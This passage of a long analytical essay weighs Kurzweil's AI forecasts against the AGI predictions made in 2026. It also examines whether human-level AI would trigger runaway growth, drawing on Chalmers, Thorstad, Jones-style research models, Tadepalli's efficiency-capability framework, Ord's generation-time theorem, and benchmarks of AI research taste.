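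For 2019, the volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, mostly about virtual reality, and judged all five false. They gave the highest marks to predictions that a human underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a political issue. Another commenter noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. This is surprising because his method is to extrapolate from hardware trends.

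Kurzweil's success rate fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to about 24% for those twenty years ahead, and his 1999 book gave 2029, thirty years ahead, as the date for passing the Turing test. His record alone is therefore a weak reason to believe the 2029 date. The abilities of current AI are much better evidence.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

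Another of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI in two to three years, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029. His date is later than Legg's, but his forecast is bolder because his standard is much closer to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes the "Einstein Test" Hassabis proposes, in which a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

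| Forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg, November 2026 | cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | the full range of human cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | several criteria, including a two-hour Turing test | median November 2030 |
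| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | at least 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | the same | median 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast changed a lot in three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised it mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate implied an amount of speed-up from AI that had less than a 4% chance in even the group's most aggressive August forecast. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so another estimate could easily change the forecast again.

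Their probabilities are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Armstrong and Sotala treat conditional claims of this kind as a separate type of prediction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing AGI. A 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2028 would turn a conditional forecast of 50% into an unconditional one of 35%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a conditional date. Its median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050, which amounts to roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' definition covers every non-physical occupation, including those in which AI must learn from slow or scarce feedback. The need to learn from such feedback is probably the best argument for a longer wait. Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, also lengthened the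 timeline in his August forecast to allow for shortages of training data and unknown mistakes in the model.

Most median forecasts for human-level AI have moved much closer since 2020. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts went from about fifty years away to about five. But the medians haven't moved steadily. On the question that Anthony (2020) opened on Metaculus, the median went from June 2033 in late October 2025 to November 2030 in mid-2026. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, before he and his colleagues moved towards 2027 and 2028.

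Shorter-term forecasts that can already be checked suggest that the later dates are too cautious. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The institute's experts expected AI to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

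These misses mostly concern tests, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, so people who underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve don't necessarily underestimate how fast it will affect the economy.

### Two in five freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than most tests. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how AI agents do on real, paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

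In 13 months, the best agent's odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 1:39 to roughly 7:10. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would succeed on 90% of projects around September 2027. But two measurements aren't enough to show whether the rate will hold, and the remaining projects may be the hardest.

AI can now do a substantial share of self-contained remote projects to a professional standard, but it fails at more than half of them. Even a score of 90% on this index would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which requires 90% within every occupation and sets a limit on cost. Freelance projects also have a written brief and a clear end, whereas many jobs involve deciding what needs to be done and dealing with the results for years.

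### Whether 2029 is early or late

Kurzweil's date for the Turing test now looks about right, possibly a little late. The median Metaculus forecast is 2030 for an AI that passes a long Turing test and also has several other abilities, and passing the test alone can't take longer than meeting all those criteria. For AI that can do nearly all intellectual work in every occupation, 2029 is plausible but probably still early. That is close to the forecasts of Hassabis and the AI Futures Project and about two decades before those of the expert panel, though the panel's recent misses are a reason to give its dates less weight.

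If a machine passes in 2029, how much that supports Kurzweil's theory will depend on what other theories predicted. Suppose his theory gave a 50% chance of a pass between 2027 and 2031, and a rival theory gave 10%. A pass in 2029 would multiply the odds in favour of his theory over the rival by five. But someone who ignored his formula and extrapolated the growth of training runs and time horizons since 2019 would also expect a pass around then, so a pass would barely favour his theory over that extrapolation.

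Kurzweil's intermediate predictions are a better test, and the most important ones failed. Computing stayed far more expensive than his formula implied, and brain scans did not supply the software, but companies spent far more than he assumed and found another way to develop it. If his 2029 date for human-level AI turns out to be right, it will be partly because these errors cancelled out. Similarly, he predicted that better technology would make most meetings remote in 2019, and most were remote in 2020, but because of a pandemic.

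## Whether human-level AI would set off runaway growth

Kurzweil's last claim is that once machines reach human level, they will redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle. But AI research gets harder as it advances. The cycle accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than the added difficulty slows it, and recent estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Even a cycle that never accelerates could bring very rapid progress if AI works much faster than people do.

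### Good's argument with its premises stated

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a step-by-step argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

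1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if Kurzweil's dates were wrong by a hundred years.

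The third premise needs more support than Good gave it. His reasoning shows at most that each machine could design a better one, but the machines could keep improving without ever passing a fixed level of intelligence. Chalmers therefore adds a "proportionality thesis", the claim that gains in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems".

To see why he needs it, suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. The 49th successor is then over 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each percentage gain is nine tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence will never reach 2.7 times the starting level, however many generations follow.

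Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also concerns the ability to design machines, which isn't the same as intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer. Both replies seem right, and Chalmers himself suggested that denying the thesis might be the most promising way to resist his argument.

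### Why the gains might shrink

The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar point about shrinking gains in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If a machine first improves by half of its starting intelligence, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, and so on, it can improve itself forever without becoming twice as intelligent. Walsh also argues that a machine could get better at a task without getting better at improving its ability to do that task. He doesn't think speed is enough for runaway growth either, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess.

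Thorstad gives evidence that gains usually do shrink. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from the people who study it.

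He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. He also doubts that better hardware brings proportionate gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

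The linear gains are the weakest part of this case, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as with chess ratings. The bottleneck argument is stronger, but it still allows for a lot of change. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year without being a runaway process.

Diminishing returns to research are the most serious objection to runaway growth. But the evidence for them doesn't rule it out, because runaway growth would also increase the number of researchers. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of making further progress.

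### The exponent that decides

Many recent models avoid having to define intelligence by measuring efficiency instead. Suppose that AI can already do research as well as people can. Let A be the research labour that AI supplies per unit of computing power, C the computing power available and L the total research labour, all of it now done by AI:

L = CA.

Doubling A lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, even if none of them is any smarter. Ord points out that this is really a labour explosion. It doesn't require intelligence to rise in proportion to hardware, so Thorstad's point about transistors doesn't affect it.

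In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research advances:

dA/dt = δL^λ · A^(1−β).

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who get in one another's way, so that doubling their number multiplies progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Substituting CA for L gives

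dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β),

which has the form

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

This is the equation considered earlier for Kurzweil's growth of knowledge, but its exponent, r, now represents the balance between two effects. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining problems are harder. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth accelerates.

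In the table, the first doubling takes one year for every value of r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

The exponent r determines whether progress speeds up, but the starting pace matters just as much in practice. Suppose AI researchers needed only a month to double AI's efficiency the first time. Even with r at 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, efficiency would grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in about 20 months.

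Conversely, when r is barely above 1, acceleration can be hard to notice for a long time. With r at 1.02, if the first doubling takes one year, A doubles 10.7 times in the first ten years, compared with ten times for an ordinary exponential. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes the same point about economic models, in which an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to show the acceleration.

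### Estimates of the threshold

Nobody can measure r directly, because people have done most AI research so far. But Jones's equation offers an indirect method. The growth rate of A is δL^λ · A^(−β), and it stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. During a period of steady progress, therefore,

λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L.

This ratio is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, though the two numbers usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and r is 1.1.

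By Bloom's figures, chip research was far above this threshold, even though Thorstad uses the industry as a prime example of diminishing returns. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. This shows that research can get eighteen times harder and still sustain itself if its product does more research. It doesn't show that chips could improve explosively, because the calculation leaves out increasingly expensive factories and the time needed to build them.

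For AI software, the ratio is much closer to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates by several groups, including Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Central estimate of the ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
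| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so we can't tell from these data whether growth would accelerate. The data also come from periods in which computing power was growing fast. If some of the progress credited to researchers came from larger experiments, the true ratios are lower.

### Efficiency and capability

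In the simple model, research is a quantity of labour, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, written α, and "efficiency" is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. People have to do the rest. How far extra output on some tasks can make up for too little on others depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If there are L human researchers, total research can never exceed

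L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

however many AI researchers there are. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If σ is zero, so that research needs every task in fixed proportions, people can make research at most ten times faster by concentrating on the remaining tenth. This is Thorstad's bottleneck. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. The severity of a bottleneck therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well for AI research.

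In this model, an explosion on fixed hardware requires two conditions. AI must become efficient quickly enough to supply more and more labour, and it must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep them from limiting growth. Greater capability without greater efficiency isn't enough, because the same computing power gets spread over more tasks. Each condition has its own ratio, with a threshold of 1.

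Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by that of the second gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold.

For capability, Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023 and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He assumes that the horizon separates the tasks AI can do from those it can't, and estimates from task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting ratio is 3.45, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

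These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli also drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In 37% only the capability condition held, in 7% only the efficiency condition held, and in the other 7% neither did. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since the ranges are meant to cover the published evidence and the data describe the past.

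Most of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency gains. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines is based on the falling price of running AI models and would give a ratio of about 1.4 on its own. Another, from Hans Gundlach's team, counts only gains that don't depend on larger training runs and would give a ratio of about 0.1. Because the model holds hardware fixed, this low estimate deserves more weight than being one of four might suggest. Still, it covers only selected improvements to training, and AI researchers might find others.

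The model assumes that AI never takes over every task. It also treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions as just another gain in efficiency, so it could miss an explosion that such skill would cause.

### Whether scarce computing power prevents acceleration

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and a million extra researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips.

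To see how much this matters, suppose that research output R depends equally on labour L and on computing power for experiments E, both set to 1 at the start:

R = [½L^ρ + ½E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ now measures how easily researchers can make up for missing experiments. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour by a million while experimental computing power stays the same.

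| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 250,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, a million times as much labour only doubles the pace of research, and adding still more cannot raise it beyond that. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this elasticity, and its results support both sides of the dispute. According to Tadepalli, they range from zero, where extra labour is useless without extra computing power, to above 1, where the two are good substitutes.

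Automation might get round the bottleneck by spreading beyond software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that reinforce one another, and an economy that reinvests its extra output. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This condition matters because the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that growth from AI would otherwise trail off as the tasks still done by humans became the limit. Six years also seems short for an economy that has to build new factories and power stations.

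The other way around a shortage of computing power is to choose better experiments. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others do from two has in effect doubled the available computing power. The best evidence on whether AI can do this appeared in 2026.

### Rounds that take time

The equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it changes the conditions for infinite growth.

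If r = 2, A becomes infinite at a finite date in the continuous equation. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite in every year because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

Infinite growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain from it, Ord's theorem says that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

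T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

If the rounds shrink too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each one. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on become as short as you like, but their total length grows without limit. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, so even a constant gain from each round would be enough for a singularity.

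Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had given an example in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it could happen without any gain in intelligence, though intelligence could grow too if each machine were 10% more intelligent than the last.

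The result changes completely if every round must take at least three months. The third column of the table adds this minimum, and the last column also caps speed at 1,000 times the original.

| Year | Solomonoff's example | Rounds of at least three months | With a ceiling as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 31 |
| 5 | none | 512 | 339 |
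| 6 | none | 8,192 | 891 |
| 7 | none | 131,072 | 992 |

Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds are getting shorter. Once they reach three months, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth. As speed approaches the ceiling, the curve becomes logistic. Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might well go through these phases, starting from the slower exponential growth that human researchers produce. The middle phase is exponential only if each round multiplies ability by a constant factor. If the factor kept rising, growth would remain faster than exponential, but ability would still not become infinite in a finite time.

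A minimum generation time is very likely. Ord gives examples of rounds of improvement that take decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, and others that take months, such as improving how a model is trained. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but these rewrites would probably soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same.

The theorem rules out less than it seems to, because growth without a singularity can be far more dramatic for people living through it than growth with one. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four rounds, which take about two years. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Here A reaches infinity after about 101 years, but a year before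 that it is still only about 460.

This result supports Kurzweil's preference for double exponential growth over an infinity. Ord arrived at much the same equation independently, before learning that Kurzweil had proposed it. In continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential yet never become infinite only if it follows a very particular formula. But when rounds have a minimum length, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite, so Kurzweil's choice looks much more reasonable than his argument from a finite universe made it seem.

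### AI doing AI research

AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that develop it. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems and that this is speeding up its work, but that AI can't yet design and build its successor alone. Pouladian, an investor, quotes Anthropic's figure that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company was adding to its software as of May 2026. But writing code is only part of research. If it used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes none, research goes only twice as fast.

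The remaining work includes deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately in *TasteVal*, for which they wrote eight new research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts. The AI model being tested describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding system under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

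A model's score is the amount of computing the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the amount the model needed to match it. If the expert used 40 hours of computing and the model used 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The scores of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

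This matters for the dispute over bottlenecks because it suggests that AI can get more out of scarce experiments as well as supply cheap labour. However, in the same data, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their lead over experts at the end of the 40 hours is growing far more slowly. Diminishing returns within each task would produce this pattern.

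Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system check 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. It found no truly new components, and most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts hadn't invented anything new either, so this doesn't show that the models are less original than people. But progress might slow if future gains depend on new ideas.

The tasks are easier than real AI research because they fit on one chip and have a clear score that a program can calculate in minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the scores of the two models they tried fell by at least half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, because it supplies the problem.

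Other tests suggest that choosing problems is harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. It is also difficult to train models to choose good questions, since it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

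If the three-month doubling applied to real AI research and continued, some forecasts would change a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's August estimates for everything else. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone made progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations. The models they tested also benefited from rapidly growing training runs, so the trend doesn't show how fast research taste would improve on fixed hardware.

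A second calculation shows how much depends on complete automation. It comes from a paper on self-improving AI by two METR researchers and seven other economists, described in METR (2026). According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the economists calculated that progress would sustain itself if each point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability increased effective research effort by more than about 15%. They estimated the actual effect at about 9%, without counting research taste. Including TasteVal's results makes self-sustaining progress possible over most of the range the economists consider plausible, provided AI does all the research. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, self-sustaining progress is possible only in the upper half of that range, and it is not possible anywhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.
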